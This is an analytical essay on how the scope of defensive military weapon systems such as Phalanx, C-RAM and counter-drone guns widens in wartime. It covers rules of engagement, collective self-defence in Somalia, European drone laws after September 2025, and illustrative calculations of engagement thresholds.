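# How defensive military AI systems widen their scope under operational pressure

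## What defensive military AI systems are and what bounds their scope

Defensive military systems protect a particular ship, base, vehicle, group of troops, stretch of airspace or computer network from attack. Many of them can find and engage a target with no human input at the moment of firing, because missiles, shells and malicious code arrive faster than people can react. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

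The scope of each of these systems is the set of limits that designers and commanders place on it: what it may engage, where, when, on what evidence, with what result and on whose decision. Scope tends to widen in war, sometimes because a commander orders it and sometimes through habit, until nobody can say who chose the change. This matters because a gun that endangers nobody while it shoots at rockets can kill the pilot of a light aircraft after its crew changes one or two settings.

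Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term "artificial intelligence" covers military systems so different that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Most defensive weapons that have been used in combat follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning, in which software derives its own criteria from example data, came later and has spread unevenly.

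### The engagement cycle

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, shows how such a weapon works. It is a close-in weapon, the last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it is the only deployed close-in weapon that can do everything by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed. The naval reference site NavWeaps lists the steps and distances.

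The Phalanx search radar detects an object at about 10 nautical miles, and the software begins to track it. The software then checks whether the object is closing on the ship, whether its heading and speed would let it hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a set minimum and maximum. An operator can change those speed limits by hand. Phalanx does not read the friend-or-foe signal that friendly aircraft transmit, so it classifies objects by their motion alone, regardless of whose they are.

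At about 5 miles, the software ranks the threats and a second radar locks on. The decision to fire then depends on the mode. In automatic mode, the gun fires on any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, starting at about 2 miles. The radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target so that the system can direct the rounds onto the target. The software automatically counts a target as killed if it vanishes from the radar, or if it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. The gun then turns to the next threat. The software can handle six threats at a time.

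A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, covers 10 nautical miles in about a minute and the last two in about twelve seconds. One of the Phalanx gun's standard rounds is effective only within 1,490 metres, a distance the missile covers in about five seconds. In January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before Phalanx destroyed it, according to an unnamed defence official in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The official would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it sooner.

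Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three roles a person can have in this cycle. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it proceeds by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop, though they warn that public information is scarce. The newest Phalanx version, Block 1B, has control stations from which operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, by its manufacturer RTX. This helps against a speedboat, but when a missile is twelve seconds away, people have to make most of their judgements earlier, when they choose the mode, set the speed limits and decide whether to switch the gun on.

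### The main families

Air defence systems are by far the most common kind. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries in 2017, and 63 of those countries had more than one type. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that had a human-supervised autonomous mode. The counts differ partly because an automatic system need not have such a mode. Both predate the full-scale war in Ukraine and the mass use of cheap attack drones, so today's figures are probably higher.

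On land, the family includes Centurion C-RAM, a Phalanx gun on a trailer that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds destroy themselves in flight so that live ammunition does not fall on people below. The shipboard Phalanx can also fire at fast attack craft, but C-RAM can engage only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

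Vehicle protection systems work on the same principle over a much shorter distance. Israel's Trophy, which guards Merkava tanks, detects an incoming anti-tank missile or rocket-propelled grenade, assesses its speed and trajectory, and fires to break it up. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launch point is at least 400 metres away; one that needs half a millisecond can stop a missile from within 10 metres. No person can approve a shot on that timescale. All 17 models in the SIPRI survey therefore run the whole cycle automatically, and the crew can only override the system or shut it down.

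Sentry guns are rarer and raise a different concern because their targets are people. South Korea's Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a human figure at 3 kilometres by day, but it relies on heat and movement, which do not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to operate without a human. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. According to DODAAM, every user had chosen that mode, though the autonomous mode remained in the product.

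Counter-drone systems borrow from air defence. The Navy, for example, lists drones among the targets of Phalanx Block 1B, along with helicopters and small fast boats. Specialised systems combine radar, radio receivers and cameras with jammers, guns or interceptors. In cyber defence, the "weapon" is software, and engaging a target usually means blocking traffic or isolating a machine. An intrusion-prevention system on a military network compares traffic with stored signatures of known attacks and cuts the connection when it finds a match.

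In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen called the use of machine learning in weapons "still experimental", chiefly because learned behaviour is hard to predict. That has changed, but the clearest public examples are offensive weapons. Wood and colleagues cite South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose maker advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which they note is less than ten hours of film. Phalanx, C-RAM and the vehicle systems in the SIPRI survey instead apply fixed rules to speed and trajectory. Learned classifiers are more obviously useful in counter-drone work, where a camera must tell a small drone from a bird, and in cyber defence, where software can learn normal traffic patterns and flag departures from them. It is hard to establish how much of this militaries have fielded, because they keep many details secret.

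### Six dimensions of scope

Hardware sets only the outer limit of what a system may do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius, a family of American drones that can reportedly run an entire mission alone, but whose operators still make the final decision on each strike. Software settings, standing orders and rules of engagement, which state when, where, how and against whom a military may use force, set narrower limits. A crew can change a software setting in seconds, much faster than it could install a new radar.

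Six dimensions describe the resulting scope. An imaginary gun that guards a base and may hit incoming rockets within 2 kilometres can illustrate them, with its scope widened once along each dimension.

| Dimension | What it fixes | The gun as fielded | One widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What it may hit | Rockets | Attack drones as well |
| Place | Where it may hit them | Within 2 km of the base | Within 4 km |
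| Time | When it may fire | While the rocket alarm is on | Day and night |
| Trigger | What evidence permits a shot | A predicted impact inside the perimeter | Any track heading towards the base |
| Effect | What it may bring about | Destruction of the rocket in the air | Return fire too, from a mortar crew that receives the launch point |
| Authority | Who decides | An operator approves each burst | The gun fires unless an operator stops it |

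None of these steps looks reckless by itself, since a base under drone attack needs something that stops drones, but their side effects compound. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, from about 13 square kilometres to about 50, and the new ground may include a road or a village. Adding drones means lowering the minimum target speed, because a rocket arrives at several hundred metres a second while a propeller-driven attack drone cruises at around 50. A small civilian aeroplane cruises at about the same speed as the drone. The old minimum had protected it, although nobody had set it for that purpose. With the lower minimum, the looser trigger and the change of authority all in place, the gun will now fire at a lost private pilot unless an operator notices in time.

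### Authorised expansion, drift and misidentification

When a defensive system hits something it should not have hit, its scope may have widened because the rules or settings changed beforehand. If a person or machine misread an object under unchanged rules and settings, the error is misidentification, which may be disastrous but does not widen the system's scope.

According to NavWeaps, Iraq fired a Silkworm missile at a group of allied ships during the 1991 Gulf War, and the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx aboard a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri, injuring no one. Such errors can also happen when a person is in the loop. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice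 target. Its Phalanx was under manual control, but the radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target behind it, and the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

If the rules or settings did change, the change is authorised expansion when someone with the authority to make it openly decided on it as a whole, and drift when no one did. Block 1B is authorised expansion because the Navy publicly added boats, helicopters and drones to the gun's targets through an upgrade programme with a new sensor. For an example of drift, suppose a sergeant at the imaginary base lowers the gun's minimum speed during one night of drone attacks, which his orders allow. The next shift keeps the setting, and a month later every gun on the base uses it, although no order requires it.

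Real cases can mix the categories, so the test has to be applied to each step separately. If the Jarrett's captain had switched to automatic only that morning, the switch would have been an authorised widening of the system's authority, and the burst that hit the Missouri would have been a misidentification within it. Scope can also drift without any change in settings, when crews come to read "incoming" more loosely than the people who wrote the order did. This changes the rules as applied, so it counts as a rule change. Machine learning adds a harder case, since an engineer who retrains a classifier on new images may change what it accepts as a target without editing any written rule. It makes sense to treat a retrained model as a changed setting, because otherwise a widening of scope would look like a series of errors.

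### Mission creep and function creep

Two older terms describe parts of this process. "Mission creep" entered American newspapers in 1993, during the intervention in Somalia. The operation had begun the previous December as a limited effort to protect famine relief, with more than 38,000 troops from 21 nations, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Operation Restore Hope in Somalia*. By the summer, under a new United Nations mandate, American forces were hunting a faction leader. A raid in Mogadishu on 3 October 1993 left eighteen American soldiers dead.

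*Mission Creep* (Beech, 1996), a US Army study, finds that much of the mission's expansion in Somalia was authorized, although the episode is usually described as a mission that grew unnoticed. President Clinton later said that the reports of the raid had dumbfounded him, but he had ordered the special operations troops to Somalia, his administration had strongly supported the UN resolution that called for the leader's capture, and the press had covered earlier raids. The link between policy and operations failed because political aims shifted quickly and commanders had to catch up with them or guess.

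The term "mission creep" blurs the distinction between authorised expansion and drift. *Mission Creep in Military Lawyering* defines it as a "gradual, unauthorized broadening" of a mission, which would exclude much of what happened in Somalia. A 1998 typology by the analyst Adam Siegel, summarised in The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control*, is more useful because it separates four kinds. Forces may take on extra tasks that the original objective turns out to need (task accretion), or tasks that enlarge the mission (mission shift). They may move towards new objectives without anyone saying so (mission transition), or a leader may explicitly choose to change the mission (mission leap). A leap is authorised expansion and an unstated transition is drift; the other two could be either, depending on who decided. Mission creep explains the pressure that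 comes from the wider mission, where a change in the force's purpose also changes what its defensive systems are used for.

The term "function creep" comes from the study of technology and surveillance, where it broadly means the expansion of a technology beyond its original purposes. In *The Concept of Function Creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but none had analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Transformative" is the important word because a change can look like more of the same and still turn the system into something else. For example, lowering one speed setting can turn an anti-rocket gun into a gun that may shoot at crewed aircraft. Koops also notes that people use the phrase to express disapproval, while those who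 approve of an expansion call it innovation.

An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that definitions like his treat repurposing as an exception, when it is normal for algorithmic systems. The history of Phalanx partly supports this. According to *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article by Kunstmann (2025), the Navy has adapted Phalanx for land defence against rockets and mortars, as the base for a missile launcher and as a platform for lasers. But each of those roles took a development programme with engineers, budgets and new equipment, which gave people several chances to object. Software can be repurposed with less of this work and fewer chances to object. The closer a defensive system comes to being a general sensor with a configurable list of targets, the better the institute's description fits it.

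### Operational pressure

Combat adds pressures that neither term covers well. The most obvious is short warning, which affects the authority to fire. If approval takes ten seconds and the missile arrives in twelve, a crew will want to stop approving shots one by one. Large numbers of attackers create the same pressure, because an operator cannot judge thirty tracks as carefully as one.

Losses change what people regard as prudent. In 1987 two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx gun was in standby, and a captain who remembers that will be slow to switch the gun off. Fatigue has a less visible effect, because tired crews leave settings as they found them and a measure meant for one night becomes the normal state. Ammunition is also limited, and a full Phalanx magazine holds 1,550 rounds, which last about 21 seconds at the top rate of fire.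 When stocks run low, crews are tempted to attack the launcher instead of each thing it launches, or to use a cheap gun against targets it was never meant for. Commanders add pressure too, since an air base commander who has to keep the runway open will want the gun live at all hours, even when friendly aircraft are coming in to land.

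## How self-defence rules of engagement widen

Rules of engagement (ROE) can widen what a defensive weapon does without any change to the weapon itself. If two destroyers have identical radars and missiles, a captain who is allowed to fire at an aircraft that seems about to attack will shoot at more targets than one who has to wait for the attack. Most known cases involve people, namely pilots, sentries, ships' captains and the ministers who instruct them. Wider rules also affect automated systems, because an engineer or a crew has to turn the rules into settings.

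### Law, policy and military need

International and national law set the outer limit of rules of engagement (ROE). Governments then add policy, for instance by withholding a lawful weapon because its use would turn foreign opinion against them, and commanders add what the mission needs. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, gives the risk of escalation as one reason for a tighter rule, since American forces should not push a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response of its own. Under the model rules in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which any country can adapt, ROE may be stricter than the law but never looser.

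American forces operate under the Standing Rules of Engagement, issued as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Instruction 3121.01B. The instruction took effect on 13 June 2005 and was still current when the Army's handbook appeared in 2020. Much of it is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy after a freedom-of-information request.

The Standing Rules separate self-defence from mission accomplishment. A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit. Superiors can restrict the force a unit uses to carry out its mission, but those restrictions do not limit unit self-defence, the one authority that superiors cannot withhold. This prevents a distant headquarters from forbidding troops to shoot back. A commander who may not attack a militia under the mission rules may still fire if the militia counts as a threat, so the threshold for calling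 it a threat matters a great deal. The *Operational Law Handbook* acknowledges that the line between self-defence and mission accomplishment is not always clear and can vary with the level of command.

The power to make each decision sits at a different level:

| Decision under the US rules | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Defend the unit and other US forces nearby | Any unit commander |
| Judge that an attack is imminent | Forces at any level |
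| Limit self-defence by individual members of a unit | The unit commander |
| Defend designated foreign forces | Only the President or the Secretary of Defense |
| Declare a force hostile | Authorities set out in a classified appendix |
| Permit a restricted weapon or tactic | The President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander, depending on the measure |
| Tighten rules that the Secretary has approved | Any commander, who must then notify the Secretary |

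The rule in the last row creates an odd incentive, since commanders have to report up the chain when they narrow the approved rules but not when they use them fully.

The two models also differ on weapons and tactics that the rules don't mention. The Standing Rules let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless a rule restricts it or reserves it to a superior. The Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues forbids anything the rules leave out, except individual and unit self-defence. A senior commander can also retain a rule, which means that subordinates need specific approval before they use it. If new equipment gives a gun an automatic mode that no rule covers, the Standing Rules allow its use unless another policy restricts it, while under the Sanremo handbook someone has to decide to allow it.

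### From an attack under way to an attack expected

The Standing Rules permit self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. According to the Department of Defense text, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Forces judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

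Suppose a militia has a rocket launcher near an American base. Firing rockets at the base is a hostile act, and aiming the launcher at it shows hostile intent on almost any reading. American forces acted one step earlier in 2024, when they hit Houthi missiles in Yemen that they said were ready to be fired at ships in the Red Sea. If the militia is still loading rockets on to a truck an hour's drive away, the attack is not immediate, but a commander could call it imminent. The step before that is the delivery of the rockets.

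Something like that earliest step happened on 16 April 2025, when American aircraft struck boats in Somali waters that were carrying weapons to al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group affiliated with al-Qaeda. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) called the weapons an "imminent threat" to American and partner forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Doubled Its Airstrikes in Somalia, Surpassing 2024 Levels* (2025). The US government already treated al-Shabaab as a wartime enemy, so it may not have needed to claim an imminent threat to justify the strike legally. Even so, AFRICOM applied the word "imminent" to weapons that had not yet reached the people who would fire them.

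Both definitions also go beyond physical danger to include force, or the threat of force, that would prevent or impede the mission of US forces. If a militia blocks a road and threatens to shoot at a convoy that tries to pass, the convoy could turn round unharmed, but the militia has still shown hostile intent because it is using a threat to stop the mission. Mission creep therefore widens these rules without any edit to their text, because self-defence also covers each task that a government adds to the mission.

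Cole and colleagues set a somewhat firmer test than the US rules. An opponent must have the capability and the intention to attack, and the defender must reasonably believe that an attack is imminent. The defender may use force only if peaceful alternatives have failed, do not exist or would not be enough. The US rules call for a warning when time and circumstances permit. They let the response exceed the attack in means and intensity, as long as its nature, duration and scope stay within what is required. The two tests have much the same effect in a twelve-second missile engagement, because there is no time for a warning. They differ more in slow encounters with boats, vehicles and loitering drones.

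### From the unit to its partners, and from conduct to status

Self-defence can also expand to protect more people and property. Under the Standing Rules, it covers the unit and other US forces nearby, and in certain circumstances American citizens, their property and US commercial assets. A warship fighting off pirates may defend the vessel it is helping. With approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, US forces may also defend designated foreign forces, which the rules call collective self-defence. Each addition creates new potential targets, because US forces may then shoot at whoever attacks the people or property added. Cole and colleagues note that for some countries, self-defence may not include a right to use force to protect another nation's citizens.

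Once the competent authority declares a force hostile, US troops may attack its members on sight, even if they pose no threat (because they are asleep, for example), unless they are surrendering or are too sick or badly wounded to fight. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a shift from conduct to status as the basis for an attack. Authority to act in self-defence ends when the attacker stops being a threat, whereas a declared status lasts until somebody withdraws it.

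### Collective self-defence in Somalia and elsewhere

American work with partner forces shows these extensions in practice. People ordered the raids and air strikes in these cases, and the weapons did not fire by themselves.

*Secret War*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Ebright, 2022), describes how the defence of partners became a basis for combat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible. It later created programmes that let the Pentagon train and equip foreign units, or support forces that helped American counterterrorism operations. The Pentagon says it does not treat these programmes as permission to use force.

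In Somalia the CIA recruited, trained and paid the Puntland Security Force, an elite unit of about 600 fighters, and after a decade handed it to the Pentagon. The Pentagon also trained the Danab Brigade, part of the Somali army. American special forces fought beside both. Yet the executive branch decided only in 2016 that the 2001 authorisation covered al-Shabaab. By the time of Ebright's report, it had never publicly said that the authorisation covered the Islamic State's Somali branch, which the Puntland unit was also fighting. American troops working with these units therefore needed another legal basis for shooting.

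US troops who came under fire could defend themselves, and collective self-defence let them protect partner forces too. According to Ebright, the Pentagon interpreted this to apply even when no American was in clear danger. In 2016, US forces invoked collective self-defence for a strike on a militia that was a rival of their partner, the Puntland Security Force, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022).

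In the Philippines, American troops had orders to fight only in self-defence. They set up bases near the Islamist group Abu Sayyaf, patrolled around the bases, exchanged fire with attackers and rescued Filipino soldiers who came under fire. Al Jazeera found in 2011 that they had fought many groups hostile to the government. The Philippine government imposed one important limit by forbidding the Americans to pursue a separatist group with which it was holding peace talks. In Cameroon, American troops on a mission to "advise and assist" a local force shot and killed one of that force's opponents. Presidents Trump and Biden both relied on unit and collective self-defence to fight Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

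The government's legal case begins with the president's power to repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress, which even its critics accept. Before 2001, executive-branch lawyers had already extended this into a power to use force short of all-out war for important national interests. The Pentagon treats the defence of designated partners as part of the president's inherent authority. AFRICOM also says it carries out its strikes in Somalia at the Somali government's request, which answers the objection that they violate Somalia's sovereignty but not that Congress never approved them. Another argument is practical, that a local force is unlikely to keep cooperating with Americans who watch it come under attack and do nothing.

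Ebright finds no basis for the collective version of self-defence in the Constitution's text or history. The report's stronger objection is that the Pentagon can choose a partner already at war, station trainers beside it and cite self-defence when the shooting starts, which in effect lets the Pentagon choose whom to fight. Ebright reports no evidence that anyone has designed a programme for this purpose, and writes for an institute that campaigns for tighter limits on presidential war powers.

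The Standing Rules nevertheless support the point about placement. Under them, US forces should not enter or remain in areas where foreign forces are fighting each other unless the proper authority directs it. The rules go further for anti-drug operations, where troops may not accompany local police or soldiers on field operations without the Secretary of Defense's approval, and may not use self-defence to justify taking over the local forces' job. The drafters evidently saw how a training mission could become a combat mission, and they wrote a rule against it only for anti-drug operations.

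Designating a partner is an authorised expansion, at least within the executive branch. The expansion that follows is closer to drift, because the partner's conflicts can add enemies whom nobody in Washington chose. Congress could have scrutinised this more closely if it had received the information. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Unchecked and Uncooperative* lists collective self-defence operations among the subjects on which the White House and the Pentagon delayed reports or failed to submit them.

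Later strikes show how much the label can cover. AFRICOM's *Federal Government of Somalia engages al-Shabaab with support from U.S. Forces* describes a case that fits the original idea well. On 31 December 2024 American aircraft struck al-Shabaab, killing ten fighters by the command's first estimate, and US forces evacuated Somali soldiers whom the group had attacked. AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting ISIS-Somalia* (2025) describes a case that fits less closely. It announced a "collective self-defense airstrike" on 24 April 2025 but mentioned no attack on a partner, and justified the strike by the group's proven "will and capability to attack U.S. forces". Will and capability are the two elements of the Sanremo test for hostile intent, but here they describe the group's record rather than an imminent attack, so a label meant for responses to conduct was applied to a strike justified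 by status.

In June 2025, AFRICOM used the label for a strike on the 14th but not for strikes on the 19th and 28th. The public could not tell from the brief announcements whether the legal basis had changed or only the wording.

### European drone rules after September 2025

European governments widened their rules more openly. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied aircraft shot down several. Within weeks, Poland and three other NATO members had moved to make it easier to fire at drones.

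Poland's forces could already fire at intruders, but in earlier incidents they had usually tracked the object without firing. On 22 September Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Poland would, without discussion, shoot down objects that violated its territory and flew over it, but he urged more caution in less clear situations. His announcement was about how readily the forces would use their existing authority to fire.

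On 23 September, Lithuania's parliament changed the law to allow the armed forces to shoot down any drone that violated the country's airspace. Previously, they had needed grounds to treat the drone as dangerous.

In 2025 Romania passed a law that let its forces destroy drones in peacetime, but it still lacked detailed rules for applying the law when its F-16 pilots followed a drone on 13 September. The pilots decided not to fire because of the risk to people below. The Supreme Council of National Defence approved the rules on 25 September.

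In peacetime, German law allowed the armed forces to divert an aircraft, threaten it or fire warning shots, but not to destroy it. The previous cabinet proposed changing this for drones in January 2025, before an election ended its term. In autumn 2025 the new cabinet backed bills that would strengthen the federal police's powers against drones and let the armed forces shoot at them in support of the police. The September incursions appear to have sped up a change already under way.

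All four moves are cases of authorised expansion. Lithuania's most clearly changes the evidence needed to fire, because forces have to establish where the target is rather than judge whether it is dangerous. It is also a much smaller step than striking a launch site, because the response stays over Lithuania's own territory.

Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, the chair of NATO's Military Committee, raised that larger step in an interview with the Financial Times around 1 December 2025. He said that the alliance was considering a more aggressive response to Russian sabotage, cyberattacks and airspace violations, and that a pre-emptive strike could be considered a "defensive action". He added that this was further from NATO's usual thinking and that questions of law and jurisdiction remained. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the remark extremely irresponsible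 and a sign that NATO was ready to escalate. Some eastern European diplomats had been urging the alliance to stop only reacting. Cavo Dragone did not change any rule, but he applied the flexible idea of imminence to a whole alliance.

### Wide rules and exposed forces

Critics say that broad self-defence rules expand the use of force, while many soldiers reply that narrow rules get people killed. Gaston (2017) gives evidence from Afghanistan for both views. One investigator of the war's conduct called the way US troops used self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012, and other military studies found something similar. But most European states base self-defence on domestic law, which can stop their troops from responding to ambiguous or indirect threats. A British soldier told Gaston that this made it much more likely that comrades would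 go home in body bags. Extra permissions in the mission rules only partly offset these limits.

Supporters of wide rules of engagement often cite the bombing of the US Marine barracks at Beirut airport. On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into the building and killed 241 American service members. The sentries were under orders to keep magazines out of their rifles, and the truck was past them before they could fire. A Pentagon commission under Admiral Robert Long found that the Marines' rules had left them in the wrong frame of mind for such an attack. Guards at the embassy had looser rules, which reinforced the idea that troops at the airport faced less danger. The commission also blamed commanders for housing so many men in one building. The bombing supports the case for wider rules, although loaded rifles might not have stopped a heavy truck.

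The attack on USS Stark in 1987 is weaker evidence for widening the rules than people often assume. The Navy's investigation found that the rules already allowed the captain to warn the approaching Iraqi aircraft and to fire first if it ignored the warning. The crew misread the aircraft's intent and did not recognise the danger in time, partly because Americans in the Gulf did not expect an Iraqi attack. Wider rules would not have corrected that mistake.

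Wide rules alone do not lead to more strikes. AFRICOM reported ten air strikes in all of 2024 and at least eight in the six weeks from 1 February 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Standing Rules had included collective self-defence since long before 2024, so it cannot explain the increase. A new administration's priorities and the fighting in Somalia are more plausible causes. The rule meant that a justification was already available when the pressure to strike grew.

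After the Stark attack, the Navy stressed to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to take the first hit. Fourteen months later the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter. The new emphasis was at most one of several causes, but the two cases show the errors that anyone judging hostile intent has to balance, which are firing too late and firing on a harmless aircraft.

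### Hostile intent as sensor criteria

Neither rulebook reduces hostile intent to a checklist. The Department of Defense text tells commanders to use their best judgement, together with intelligence and the political and military situation, because no list of actions can define hostile intent in all cases. Cole and colleagues likewise offer examples which may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances. An automatic weapon, however, needs criteria that its sensors can measure. Four of the Sanremo examples show what happens in translation:

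| Sign of hostile intent | What a sensor can measure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts an attack profile | Heading, speed and altitude | A damaged aircraft or an approach to a nearby airport |
| Closes within weapon range | Distance, with a guess at the weapon | A normal route that passes close by |
| Points a radar at the defender | Radio frequency and pulse pattern | A nervous crew that wants to warn or identify |
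| Ignores a warning | No reply and no change of course | A broken radio, the wrong frequency or nobody on board |

The same handbook also lists illumination with fire-control radar (third row) among the steps a defender can take to test an opponent's intentions. If both sides follow this advice, each gives the other evidence of hostility.

The Standing Rules list several things to consider before firing at an airborne object: identification may be difficult, civilian aircraft may be present, and the aircraft may be lost, in distress, hijacked or flown by a defector. None of these shows up reliably in speed, heading or altitude. A pilot defecting to a ship may fly the same course at the same speed as one attacking it. Software that reads only the track cannot weigh a distress call or a report that a defection is likely, as a person can.

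Defensive software expresses imminence as a number. Suppose a base's software treats an approaching object as an imminent threat if it could arrive within 60 seconds. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second would meet that limit at 3 kilometres. If the commander raises the limit to 120 seconds, the distance doubles to 6 kilometres and the area covered quadruples. Even the 60-second limit would include an airliner 15 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, if its course happened to point at the base. A wider reading of "imminent" in the ROE can therefore bring a lot of innocent traffic within the criteria.

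A numerical threshold has advantages, though. When officers gradually read "imminent" more loosely, they leave little trace, whereas a system can log who changed a threshold from 60 to 120 and when. Fixed criteria also do not depend on a crew's assumptions. A rule based on distance and heading might well have flagged the aircraft that attacked the Stark, despite the belief that Iraqi pilots were unlikely to shoot. It would also have flagged other flights that came as close and did nothing, so it would have been useful as an alarm but dangerous as permission to fire. Machine learning would make changes harder to trace, because a learned classifier may have no single number to inspect or log.

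The judgement also comes earlier. The Standing Rules expect forces to weigh the facts they know at the time, but whoever sets the criteria does so hours or months in advance and has to imagine those facts. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper, Bell (2025) proposes adapting ROE to autonomous weapons and, when communications fail, allowing them only limited responses under strict pre-programmed conditions. This limits what the weapon can do, but nobody can then give it new information, such as that an approaching aircraft has just called for help.

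Drones make the old tests of intent harder to apply because they have no crew to answer a radio call or react to a warning shot. Lithuania's rule avoids this problem by depending only on whether an object is a drone and whether it has violated the country's airspace. Software can apply that rule far more easily than it can judge hostile intent. The main difficulty is then identifying the object as a drone, because a small aeroplane with a failed transponder can look much like one on radar.

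## Engagement thresholds and automatic modes under attack

An air-defence crew rarely knows for certain what an approaching radar track is. The crew, or the engineers who programmed its software, must decide how likely an attack has to be before the weapon fires. This level of confidence, called the engagement threshold, can fall a long way while the rules of engagement stay the same, because it depends on how many attackers people expect and how much they fear missing one or firing on something harmless.

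### The cost of a wrong shot and the cost of a miss

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile. Shooting at a harmless aircraft causes a loss, L_false, and letting an attacker through causes another, L_miss. A crew that fires is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. A crew that holds fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. Firing is the better choice when it has the smaller expected loss, which gives the threshold:

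fire when p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold falls to 1/5, or 0.20. If a miss is nineteen times as bad, it falls to 1/20, or 0.05, and the crew should fire at a track that is almost 95% likely to be harmless. These numbers, and those in the calculations on classifiers and warning time below, are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

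How certain a captain should be before firing depends on how many people could die from either mistake. A captain who weighed the 37 deaths aboard USS Stark against two people in a light aircraft would fire at anything more than about 5% likely to be hostile (2 divided by 39). If the track might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, like the one USS Vincennes shot down, the threshold would rise to about 89% (290 divided by 327). Using a single threshold for every track therefore involves an assumption about who might be on board, even if nobody made it deliberately.

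The formula leaves out the supply of ammunition. When ammunition is scarce, the threshold should be higher, because each shot leaves fewer for later threats. The formula also omits the chance that the interceptor misses, but this makes no difference if it is as likely to miss a friend as an enemy. The most important omission is time. A crew that waits may learn more, since an aircraft can turn, answer a call or lower its landing gear. The formula therefore gives the right answer only at the last moment when a shot would still work, and a crew that applies it earlier will fire at aircraft it could soon have identified.

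People under attack tend to revise L_miss upwards because of losses they have seen or worse ones they expect. For example, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the coalition in the 2003 invasion of Iraq wanted to intercept Iraqi missiles at high altitude because it feared chemical warheads. A crew that fears nerve gas can lower its threshold for good reasons and without anyone signing off on the change.

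### How many of the tracks are hostile

The other half of the problem is p itself. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of friendly ones. That sounds reliable, but what a flag means depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. If h is that share, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that a flagged track is hostile = 0.95h / (0.95h + 0.02(1 − h))

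The effect is easier to see with 10,000 tracks, first on an ordinary day with many friendly flights and then during a heavy raid.

| | Ordinary day: 1 track in 100 is hostile | Raid: 1 track in 2 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 5,000 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Friendly tracks flagged | 198 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | about 32% | about 98% |

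A crew with a threshold of 0.50 might expect a raid on what is really an ordinary day. It would then fire at all 293 flagged tracks, believing that about six were friendly when 198 were. With the right base rate, it would not fire on a flag alone. The mistaken expectation leads the crew to shoot at far more tracks, even though the equipment, rules and threshold are unchanged.

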